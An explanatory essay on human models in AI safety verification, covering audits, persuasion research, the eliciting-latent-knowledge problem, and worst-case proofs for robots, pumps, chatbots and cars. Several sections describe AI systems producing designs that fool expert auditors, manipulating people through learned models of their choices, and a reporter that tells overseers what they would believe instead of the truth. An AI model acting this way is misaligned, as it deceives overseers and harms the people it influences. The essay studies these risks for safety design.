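This reasoning doesn't suggest that the model would be readable. An AI system could store a great deal of information about people, none of it in a form an auditor could check. The model also wouldn't necessarily be trustworthy, and one that predicts people's behaviour well enough to protect them might also help someone manipulate them.

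A designer whose specification requires sharp predictions of open-ended behaviour can therefore start with an existing general model, preferably a base model or one trained on human choices. She would still need a way to interpret what the model has learned about people, and evidence that its probabilities are right in the situations the AI system creates.

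## What risks does an accurate model of people bring into a safety system?

An accurate model of people could also help an AI system deceive them. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gave this and several other reasons to be cautious about AGI designs that use human models, and called for more research on designs that don't. At the time, Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI.

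They were mainly thinking of a system that learns what people value or would approve of and then acts on it. Some of their concerns also apply to a human model that only a verifier uses, but others hardly do.

### Audits that lose their independence

In their main example, an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data, and experts examine the designs, which look reasonable and come with persuasive arguments and figures. If the AGI knows only about tracks, tunnels and timetables, it can't aim at the experts' approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it can predict what they approve of, it may have found a design that looks good to them but isn't.

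Suppose half of the proposed designs are sound, and the experts approve 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. Then about 90% of the approved designs are sound. But if the system uses a model of the experts to pick flawed designs they will like, the experts may approve 95% of those too. Then only half of the approved designs are sound, the same share as before the audit, so the audit adds no information.

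Leaving out human models reduces this problem but does not remove it. When experts reject a design, engineers revise the system and try again, which also favours designs that pass the experts' review. If every design is flawed and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass in 20 rounds. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from a system that models the experts, because such a system can check every design it considers against its model.

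A safety proof avoids part of the problem because a small program checks it, so persuasive presentation doesn't affect the result. But people still audit the world model, which an AI system may have drafted. If that system can predict what traffic engineers will accept, it could write equations for pedestrian behaviour that look right to them but understate the risk. The engineers' approval would then be weak evidence, and they would do better to test the equations on footage that the drafting system has never had.

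Sharing one human model between several safeguards also makes them less independent. A reader of the essay gave the example of three safeguards that each work in 60% of accidents. If they fail independently, at least one works in 94% of accidents, but if they always fail together, the figure is 60%.

### Bugs, threats and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that an ordinary programming error does more harm in a system that encodes what people care about. If a bug made an AGI pursue a goal without limit, they would rather the goal were solving abstract puzzles than something closely tied to human preferences, because getting those preferences slightly wrong could produce the worst outcomes.

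OpenAI had a minor accident of this kind when it trained GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings of its text. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. Reversing the reward usually produces gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty, which kept the text natural. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The staff were asleep, so they noticed only after training had finished.

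A similar bug in a verifier might make it accept plans with a collision probability above one in a million and reject the rest. That would be dangerous, but a verifier doesn't search for harmful plans, and testing it on a few plans known to be unsafe would reveal the bug. The danger is greater if a planner uses the verifier's risk estimate as a score to improve.

If an AI system acts on an accurate account of what people value, someone could try to control it by threatening those things. Another reader objected that this is true of anyone with goals, whether or not there is a bug. The concern is smaller for a verifier, because it only accepts or rejects plans and has no concessions to make.

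The risk of manipulation is harder to dismiss, because a system with a good psychological model can predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. One reader thought this sounded like magical thinking, since a police statistician who predicts which crimes detectives will solve isn't close to building a machine that commits the perfect crime.

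Some models predict how people respond to things an AI system controls, such as words, prices or rewards. A planner can use such a model to manipulate people by searching it for the input that produces a particular choice. Narrower models carry less of this risk. A table of how often pedestrians cross, for example, would be of little use to a manipulator.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a model of people's choices can be used to steer those choices. Participants chose repeatedly between two squares, and after each choice a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a reward. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people in an ordinary version of the task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first towards one of the squares. The adversary had to place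 exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it couldn't simply give one square more rewards.

On 157 new people, the adversary raised the share of choices for the target square to 70%, from the 50% one would expect. It did this partly by placing the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. Suppose each square has 25 rewards, all placed on trials when the person has an 80% chance of choosing the target. The person will collect about 20 rewards from the target and 5 from the other square, which makes the target look four times as rewarding.

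The adversary did somewhat better against the network it had trained on, at 76%, so errors in the human model gave people a little protection. The same method can also be used for good: in another experiment, on a social exchange game, the researchers trained one adversary to produce fair outcomes. George, Iyer and colleagues claim in *Attractor Inversion* that a readable network with only four memory units can help detect this kind of covert steering. If they are right, a readable human model would help auditors as well as manipulators.

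### Agents and minds inside the model

The essay's last two concerns arise mainly when a human model is very detailed. People pursue goals, so a program that predicts them may contain parts that do too. Predicting what a planner will do can become a search through possible planners, and the search might select one whose goals conflict with the designer's. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely. Cohen and Hutter's point that a planning routine doesn't carry out its own plans also applies here.

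The other concern is harm to the simulated people themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of beings that exist inside a computer and matter morally, for example because they can feel pain. Running a human model might harm someone if the model were detailed enough to share whatever gives people moral standing.

Safety work could repeat that harm many times. A verifier who relies on sampling needs about three million collision-free simulated approaches to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a collision is below one in a million. A designer would probably also simulate collisions on purpose.

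There is no generally accepted test for whether a program can feel anything. The eight-line pedestrian program is very unlikely to, because it predicts whether someone crosses without representing anything she feels. Feeling would be much harder to rule out in a simulation of her whole brain. Designers can therefore reduce the risk of creating a program that feels by modelling only what the specification needs.

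### Is it realistic to avoid human models?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI systems without human models would be much less useful. He argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of goals an AI system might have, so twenty bits would narrow a million possible goals down to one. The most useful systems will have the most information of this kind, and a system with enough of it understands people very well. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this difficulty. Even their transit system serves human passengers, so its task is hard to specify without modelling people at all.

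Shah thought avoiding human models would matter only in a narrow set of futures. Either the whole world would agree not to deploy powerful systems that contain human models, or one developer would get far ahead and use an AI system without a human model to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. In the second case, the AI system would have to help its developer take control without considering how society might respond. Shah still had serious doubts about both plans in a later review of the essay.

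Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI system trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human writing, but developers have trained today's leading systems on human writing.

Shah's argument is about the system that acts, and it is weaker if only the verifier has a human model. A car's controller could have no model of people and still be useful, as long as the verifier rejects plans that endanger pedestrians. But if only one plan in 1,000 is acceptable, the controller will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one. Letting it learn from the verifier's decisions would speed this up, but each decision can reveal up to one bit about the human model. After a million decisions, the controller might have learned much of the information about people that the designer wanted to withhold.

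This separation fails with a chatbot, because the chatbot has already learned about people from its training text. Removing the human model from the verifier would leave that knowledge intact and make the chatbot's effects on people harder to predict. Another reader of the essay warned that strong pressure to avoid human models might produce systems that still model people, but implicitly and in ways that are hard to understand. This favours putting a readable human model in the verifier, provided it covers little more than the specification requires.

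### The human simulator

A designer might try to use an AI system's knowledge safely by asking the system questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how a system trained to answer questions may learn to say what a person would believe instead of what is true.

In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and another part searches for sequences whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might fool the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it contains information that people need. The researchers therefore train a *reporter* to answer questions such as "Is the diamond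 still on the pedestal?"

They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into terms people understand.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows a false picture. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a direct translator or a human simulator. Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong, a direct translator matches 9,900 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches them all.

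One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, which a human simulator mostly ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful. The centre looks for strategies that work even in the worst case, so its counterexample shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is.

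*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues from recent evidence that the problem is more than theoretical. It cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find patterns related to truth in models' internal activations. These findings suggest that models often contain knowledge they don't reliably express, but they don't show that training has produced a human simulator.

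Even a readable model of people could be wrong if designers take its values from a black box. Suppose engineers watch clips of a crossing, label whether each pedestrian has seen the car, and train a video network on those labels. The network might detect from a slight change in a pedestrian's walk that she hasn't seen the car, but still report that she has, because an engineer would conclude that from her face. The designer would then enter too high a probability for "sees the car" in the readable model. Eye-tracking data from volunteers would be a better check than more labels, because it doesn't depend on what engineers believe.

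### AI systems can already persuade people

People also audit safety cases and decide whether to trust them, so it matters how well AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

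The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters could choose the topics, research them in advance and win up to £1,000. The AI systems were six models from four companies.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
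| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI system gave 21.3p more.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. But a short-lived effect may be enough if it misleads an auditor on the day she approves a system.

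Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Auditors with access to data and days to check a world model should do better than paid volunteers in a 14-minute chat, although the experiments didn't test this.

### Does persuasion require a model of the person?

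Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI systems wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

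Knowing about the individual adds little to a language model's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study with 76,977 participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave language models information about the person they were talking to, such as the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average across several ways of using the information.

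A model of how people in general respond helped more. The researchers trained a network on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's belief, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies. This added 2.32 points for open-source models, but only about 0.6 for models that large AI companies had already trained extensively. This black-box human model improved persuasion without giving anyone a readable account of the person.

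*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a language model plans around what someone knows and wants. The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. In the first experiment, the target was a program that chose strictly according to its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information.

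OpenAI's model o3 succeeded in 65% of games when it could see the target's values and knowledge, but in only 6% when it had to ask about them, no better than the chance rate of about 10%. People succeeded in 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when it was hidden. When it was hidden, they also asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts.

When real people replaced the program, however, o3 persuaded them more often than humans did, and the difference was significant when o3 could see the target's state of mind. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can work without careful reasoning about the other person's mind. They acknowledge that o3 may have failed with the program for other reasons, such as trouble planning several steps ahead or adapting to an unhelpful partner. Newer models may also do better.

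*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in prediction. Six language models were asked to simulate how 391 British participants would change their opinions after reading Reddit comments. None of the models predicted the participants' initial opinions well, and none produced realistic changes when it started from opinions it had generated. Giving the models descriptions of each participant's background and personality did not consistently help.

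An AI system can therefore be persuasive without an explicit or accurate model of the person it is talking to, and designers can't prevent manipulation just by leaving such models out of the verifier. A good model could still add to the danger, as it did in the experiment with the two squares.

Researchers are already building readable models of people in conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) represents a person as a network of linked beliefs that change as someone argues with her. A language model rated its simulated conversations 81.3 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and about 64 for simulations by language models alone. A designer could use such a model to estimate whether a chatbot's advice would leave a patient with a false belief about her dose. But the chatbot could use it to find the wording most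 likely to mislead her, so the designer would have to keep the chatbot from accessing the model and limit how much it learns from the verifier's decisions.

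## Can a safety proof cover everything people might do instead of predicting it?

A list of what people might do, without probabilities, would be of little use to a manipulator, and an auditor could read it in minutes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests this kind of human model in one sentence, saying that the world model can stay interpretable if it treats human behaviour with nondeterminism. A footnote explains that the word means the same as in *nondeterministic automaton*, an abstract machine that may have several permitted next steps, with no probabilities assigned to them. The paper doesn't work through an example, but the idea is simple enough to test on one.

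### A proof for every behaviour on the list

Let Σ be the set of behaviours that the world model M allows. Each behaviour σ is a complete rule for how a person acts, including how she reacts to the AI system, and it may be random. "Steps out with probability 0.01 whenever the robot is within three metres" counts as one behaviour. The verifier has to show that

$$P_{M,\sigma}(\text{harm} \mid \text{controller}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma$$

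where δ is the specification's risk limit. As far as people are concerned, the guarantee is sound if their real behaviour is somewhere in Σ. Nobody has to know which member it is or how common it is. Engineers certify lifts in a similar way: a lift rated for 600 kilograms is safe for any group of passengers below that weight, and no one has to predict who will get in.

A guarantee for a set of behaviours also holds for every subset, so the proof still holds if people turn out to be more predictable than the designer allowed for. The guarantee also covers mixtures. If 30% of people follow one behaviour in Σ and 70% follow another, the overall risk is a weighted average of the two risks and can't exceed the larger one.

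This kind of model is easy to dispute. Suppose that, under Σ, a pedestrian may stand still or move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. An auditor can prove the list incomplete by pointing to one child on a scooter who goes faster, whereas she would need data to dispute a probability of 0.01.

The result also depends less on how the designer divides up the actions. Splitting "cross" into two actions changed the noisily rational model's prediction, but the worst case over a list stays the same when one entry becomes two. ARIA's original thesis gives a related reason for using nondeterminism: not every set of possibilities has a natural way to assign probabilities. For example, it is unclear what it would mean for all possible replies to a question to be equally likely.

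The designer can still use probabilities in some parts of the model. In the paper's formal definition, a world model returns a *set* of probability distributions for each state and action. The set might contain a single distribution for tyres on a wet road and a great many for the person at the kerb. Such sets are known as *credal sets*. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, described them in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* as a cautious extension of ordinary probability theory that represents uncertainty with ranges.

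### A robot passes someone who may step out

A delivery robot is about to pass a person standing in a hospital corridor. If she steps into its path, the chance of a collision is 0.1 at full speed and 0.001 at low speed. The specification limits the chance of a collision to 0.002 per pass.

| What the world model assumes about her | Risk at full speed | Risk at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| She steps out with probability 0.01 | 0.001 (passes) | 0.00001 (passes) |
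| She may step out with any probability | 0.1 (fails) | 0.001 (passes) |

In the second row the verifier has to allow for a person who always steps out. Low speed is safe even then, so its proof needs no estimate of how often people step out. At full speed, if $q$ is the probability that she steps out, the robot meets the specification exactly when

$$0.1\,q \le 0.002, \quad \text{that is, when } q \le 0.02$$

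The proof for full speed therefore needs only one upper bound on $q$, not an accurate model of people. Suppose the designer assumes that $q$ is at most 0.02. If the true figure is 0.0001, the robot is safe, even though 0.02 would be wrong by a factor of 200 as a prediction. If the true figure is 0.03, the robot exceeds the risk limit by half, even though the assumption is much closer to the truth.

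The proof for low speed also holds under changes that would make a prediction wrong. If people learn that the robot always brakes and start stepping out ten times as often, $q$ still can't exceed 1. A planner can't gain by finding plans where the model underestimates how often people step out, because the verifier already uses the worst case. The planner could still exploit a mistake elsewhere in the model, such as in the figure of 0.001.

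That figure also depends on how people behave. The chance of a collision once she steps out varies with whether she walks, runs or falls. So "she may do anything" means only that she may step out with any probability, in the ways the designer considered when estimating 0.001, which don't include throwing herself under the wheels.

A list can also leave out people who change their habits. Suppose Σ contains two behaviours: always passing the robot on the left, and always passing it on the right. A robot is safe with both if it watches which side someone takes the first time and keeps to the other side from then on. It isn't safe with a person who switches sides after a week, even though each of her actions is part of a behaviour on the list.

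In a more realistic case, the risk depends on when she steps out, and the verifier can't try every moment. It could search for the worst one, and ARIA's thesis includes such adversarial searches among its options, but a search may miss the worst case. A method called *branch and bound* can cover every moment. The verifier might divide a ten-second pass into ten intervals and calculate an upper limit on the risk in each. Suppose nine of these limits are below 0.002 and the last is 0.003 because the calculation is rough. The verifier splits that interval in two, calculates more precisely, and gets 0.0016 and 0.0019. This shows that the risk is below 0.002 whenever she steps out. davidad proposed letting AI systems guide such calculations, since a poor guide would make them slower but not incorrect.

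### Overcaution and the freezing robot

The robot takes longer to travel at low speed. If its full speed is 1.5 metres per second and its low speed is 0.3, a 30-metre corridor takes 100 seconds instead of 20.

Worst-case limits on risk also grow with repetition. Over 1,000 passes at low speed, the proof allows up to a 63% chance of at least one collision, because it must cover the case where all 1,000 people step out. If people step out 1% of the time, the actual chance is about 1%. A hospital that wanted a useful guarantee for a whole year would need either an even slower robot or a smaller Σ.

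A robot that has to stay out of every place a person might reach may be unable to move in a crowd. A person who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres of her starting point two seconds later, which is an area of about 28 square metres. For ten people spread around a hall of 200 square metres, these areas add up to 283 square metres. Some of them overlap, but they leave little floor that nobody could reach, so the robot probably has no permitted path.

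This is the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described how planners in a sufficiently complex crowd judge every way forward unsafe, and then stop or make unnecessary manoeuvres. Better predictions would shrink the areas to avoid, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names overly cautious predictions as one cause of freezing. But Trautman and Krause argued that the problem has little to do with predictions of individuals or the uncertainty in them.

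If four people walk side by side towards the robot and fill the corridor, a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot there contains no gap. One of them would probably step aside for the robot, but the planner can't account for that unless its model includes people making room. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) modelled this cooperation and tested the model in a field study with 488 completed runs. *TASC* (2026) still attributes freezing to planning without a model of how people make room.

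A safety proof can rely on people making room only if the designer removes from Σ everyone who won't, such as a man reading his phone. If he stays in Σ, the proof has to hold for him too, so it doesn't help that other people would step aside.

A robot can avoid this problem by using the cooperative model for planning and the cautious one for the proof. It edges forward because the cooperative model predicts that a gap will open, and the verifier only has to show that the robot can stop before hitting anyone who stays put. If the prediction is wrong, the robot loses time but doesn't hurt anyone. *CoCoNav* (2026) is similar. Its planner avoids the regions around pedestrians where possible, then a separate check either accepts the plan or switches to a certified fallback.

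Robots now freeze less than they used to. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) report over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios with *Frozone*, which predicts where the robot might get stuck and steers it around those zones. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a learned safety filter for simulated crowds of 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians. The filter succeeded more often than four other planners, with similar path lengths and travel times, and its advantage grew with crowd size. However, it enforces a relaxed version of its safety constraint, which allows some violations.

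The simulations in *EvoPlan* (2026) show a robot giving up some distance from people to keep moving. With ten people walking around a factory, about one per 120 square metres, the robot stayed roughly a metre or more away from everyone and hit nobody. Above about one person per 60 square metres, it could no longer find routes that stayed outside a personal zone of 1.2 metres, so it passed closer to people. That may be a sensible compromise, but a strict requirement to prove that it would stay outside the zone would have forced the robot to stop.

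It is also unclear how far such results extend. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report tests at densities beyond those used in development.

Covering every behaviour is much easier when the system always has a harmless option. A login program can reject any password, so a proof can cover anything an attacker might type. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a code-translation example that uses a list of what an attacker can and can't do, which is nondeterminism applied to people. Proofs of this general kind have worked before. ARIA (2025) credits HACMS, an American defence research programme, with showing a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

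### Harm that people can cause on their own

Some medical devices have a harmless option too. Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient painkiller when she presses a button, but never more than 1 milligram in any ten minutes. She gets at most 6 milligrams an hour from the pump however often she presses, so a proof of that limit doesn't need to model how pain, impatience or confusion affects her behaviour.

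But it doesn't show that she is safe from an overdose, because a visitor may bring her tablets. If Σ allows for that, no pump can meet the specification "the probability of an overdose is at most δ", even if it is switched off. The robot has the same problem, since a person can trip over it while it stands still or fall down the stairs at the end of the corridor. An absolute limit on harm fails if Σ includes people who come to harm whatever the AI system does.

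ARIA's thesis answers this with a specification that counts harm only where the person would not have been harmed if the AI system had done nothing. One way to write it is

$$P_{M,\sigma}(\text{harm if the AI acts, and none if it does nothing}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma$$

davidad's earlier draft contained a similar rule for an initial period after deployment, when only the effects of the agent's own actions would count.

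This excludes harm that people cause unaided, but not harm that takes both the person and the machine. Suppose an overdose is more than 10 milligrams. A patient who swallows 12 milligrams in tablets overdoses with or without the pump, so her case doesn't count. A patient who swallows 9.5 milligrams overdoses only because the pump then gives her 1 more. If Σ allows any quantity of tablets, the pump fails however small its dose, because a patient could swallow just enough for that dose to take her over 10 milligrams. The hospital would have to limit the tablets, for example by having nurses check what visitors bring.

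"Doing nothing" also has to be a sensible baseline. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that switching off a self-driving car's controller mid-journey would be dangerous. If doing nothing would certainly injure the passengers, then no injury to them counts against the controller, and the specification permits any kind of driving. A designer could instead compare the controller with a backup system that stops the car at the side of the road. Comparing it with an ordinary human driver would again require predicting what people do.

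A specification relative to inaction has another gap, because it ignores harm that the system fails to prevent. A fire alarm that never rings would satisfy it. ARIA's thesis also cites a decision rule based on *regret*, the difference between the result of an action and the best result available in the same circumstances. Regret is high if an alarm stays silent in a fire, but a death that no action could have prevented adds none.

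The comparison with inaction can be hard to check against data. Suppose 10% of patients come to harm with an AI system and 10% without it. The same patients may be harmed either way, so that the system harms nobody. Or the system may save 10% of patients and harm a different 10%. Each patient experiences only one of the two situations, so these harm rates can't show which is true. The verifier has to assume the second possibility and count a 10% risk, unless the world model contains a mechanism that rules it out.

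### An AI system that gives advice

Advice is the hardest case because its effect depends on what someone decides to do with it. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take one tablet a day. She may take one, ten, or give them to her child. If Σ contains every possible response to every message, it includes a patient who takes ten tablets if the chatbot writes anything, even "good morning", but stays safe if it is silent. Her probability of harm is close to 1 after any message and 0 after silence. Only a chatbot that never writes can therefore meet a strict limit on the probability of harm, even though the specification counts only harm that would not have happened if the chatbot had done nothing.

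The robot could avoid this problem by slowing down, because a collision is unlikely at low speed even if people behave as badly as possible. A chatbot has no equivalent option, because gentler words don't help if the patient may respond to any words in any way.

The designer therefore has to leave some responses out of Σ, and each omission is a claim about psychology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a *conservative over-approximation* of the AI system's relevant effects where that is feasible, meaning a set that contains everything that could happen and perhaps more. The set of all responses meets that requirement but makes the proof useless. A commenter on the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce such a set for human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit human psychology. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically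 valuable work would remain if these systems were used only for tasks that people can formally verify.

Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* goes further and calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". That is too sweeping, since the login program and the pump are counterexamples, though simple ones. The objection is much stronger for free-form advice.

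A commenter on davidad's post argued that the set of models should use enough probability for workable policies to exist, and enough worst-case reasoning to catch harmful ones. The commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in finding this balance, and that if the approach works, a much smaller example of it should work too. The robot example has this balance, because its world model uses probabilities for collisions and the worst case for the person's behaviour. The chatbot example lacks it as long as Σ contains every response.

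The designer could allow the harmful response but limit its probability. For the robot at full speed, an upper bound of 0.02 on stepping out was enough to meet a risk limit of 0.002, because only one in ten of those steps led to a collision. If taking ten tablets nearly always causes harm, the response itself needs a bound of about 0.002 to meet the same limit. That bound has to hold for every message the chatbot might write, including messages chosen for their effect. AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people, so a survey of how patients respond to ordinary leaflets would not support such a bound.

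ARIA aimed its original programme at uses where reliability is important, so it excluded entertainment, media, advertising and sales. Products in all four areas work largely by influencing what people think or want, but ARIA didn't mention the difficulty of modelling an audience. Excluding these areas doesn't remove the problem of advice, because ARIA also hoped to demonstrate decision-support tools, which affect the world through the people who use them.

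### What a verifier can still prove about advice

Some useful specifications cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, so proving them requires no model of human behaviour. For example, a verifier might prove that a chatbot never recommends a dose above the maximum for the patient's recorded weight, or that everything it writes about a drug comes word for word from an approved leaflet. These proofs don't cover what the patient does after reading the message.

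In the medical example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the world model covers the human body and environmental factors but doesn't list the patient's decisions. A proof relative to that model could show that a treatment suits the disease if the patient follows the advice.

The designer can then widen Σ to include common mistakes. Suppose a drug works at two or more tablets a day and is harmful above eight, and the designer wants a proof that covers any patient who takes up to twice the recommended number. Advice to take four tablets passes because doubling it gives eight, but advice to take six fails because doubling it gives twelve. The proof doesn't require an estimate of how many people double their dose, but it does assume that nobody takes more than double.

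A physical safeguard can remove that assumption for one kind of harm. If a locked dispenser releases at most eight tablets a day and takes back any that are left over, the patient can't get more than eight a day from it, whatever the chatbot wrote and however she understood it. The proof relies on the dispenser, so the verifier can ignore the chatbot.

One guarantee holds even if Σ contains every response. Suppose the AI system hands a patient the same leaflet that the hospital would have given her at that moment. If her response doesn't depend on who delivers the leaflet, she does the same thing in both cases, so the system adds no harm relative to doing nothing. It also adds little benefit beyond saving a nurse some time. If the system chooses a different leaflet, Σ again contains a patient who is harmed only because of that choice.

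*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also considers a rule that an AI system must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. The verifier then wouldn't need to model the patient's response, but it would need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models, according to the paper. The rule also wouldn't stop a chatbot from recommending ten tablets if it mistakenly believed that dose was safe.

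The strongest proofs are possible where a person can act on an AI system's advice only through a machine. For example, an AI system might advise the operator of an electricity grid while separate software checks each of her commands and blocks any that would overload a line. A proof about that software covers every command she might give, including one she was talked into. This kind of proof can't cover a patient's decision to stop seeing her doctor, because she can act on that decision without using a machine.

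## How can the set of allowed behaviours be kept small and still be trusted?

A useful proof often has to leave some behaviours out of Σ, the set the verifier must cover. Engineers choose what to omit based on rules of conduct, limits on how fast people move, records of past prediction errors or ranges of probability.

### Rules of reasonable conduct

A car surrounded by other cars can't protect itself if one swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) notes that a car could rule this out only by staying in the parking lot. The researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the weaker guarantee that the car will never cause an accident as long as other road users keep within reasonable limits. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into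 formulas.

The simplest formula gives a safe following distance. In the worst case it allows for, the driver ahead brakes hard, while the AI car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The AI car still stops in time if the gap is at least

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

- $v_r$ is the speed of the AI car, which is at the rear, and $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front.
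- $\rho$ is the AI car's response time.
- $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time.
- $b$ is the least it will brake afterwards.
- $B$ is the most the car in front will brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The AI car may need 65.4 metres to stop and the car in front needs 25, so d is 40.4 metres. If the designer assumes that the driver ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the car in front needs 40 metres and d falls to 25.4.

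The AI car's engineers can measure or enforce ρ, a and b. Apart from an assumption that the front car doesn't reverse, B is the only part of the formula that concerns another person's behaviour, so an auditor has just one number to dispute. But that number matters a lot. If the AI car follows at 25.4 metres and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², in the worst case the AI car hits the stopped car at about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

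Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case. A very large B would be safer, but it would disrupt traffic because the AI car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set B. A regulator can decide what drivers may assume about each other without predicting any particular driver, but this decision determines who is to blame for a crash and doesn't prevent it.

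They prefer a rule to a statistical argument partly because the statistical argument needs so much data. Showing that a car causes less than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software. The proof for the following distance still holds after such a change if the new software obeys the rule.

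UN Regulation 157 uses a model of a good driver differently, as a standard for automated lane-keeping systems. A UN forum approved the regulation in 2021, at first only for motorways, below 60 km/h and without lane changes. According to *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), the proposed regulation stated that an active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation determines which collisions are preventable by simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver", also known as the competent and careful driver. The automated system must avoid any collision that this simulated driver would avoid.

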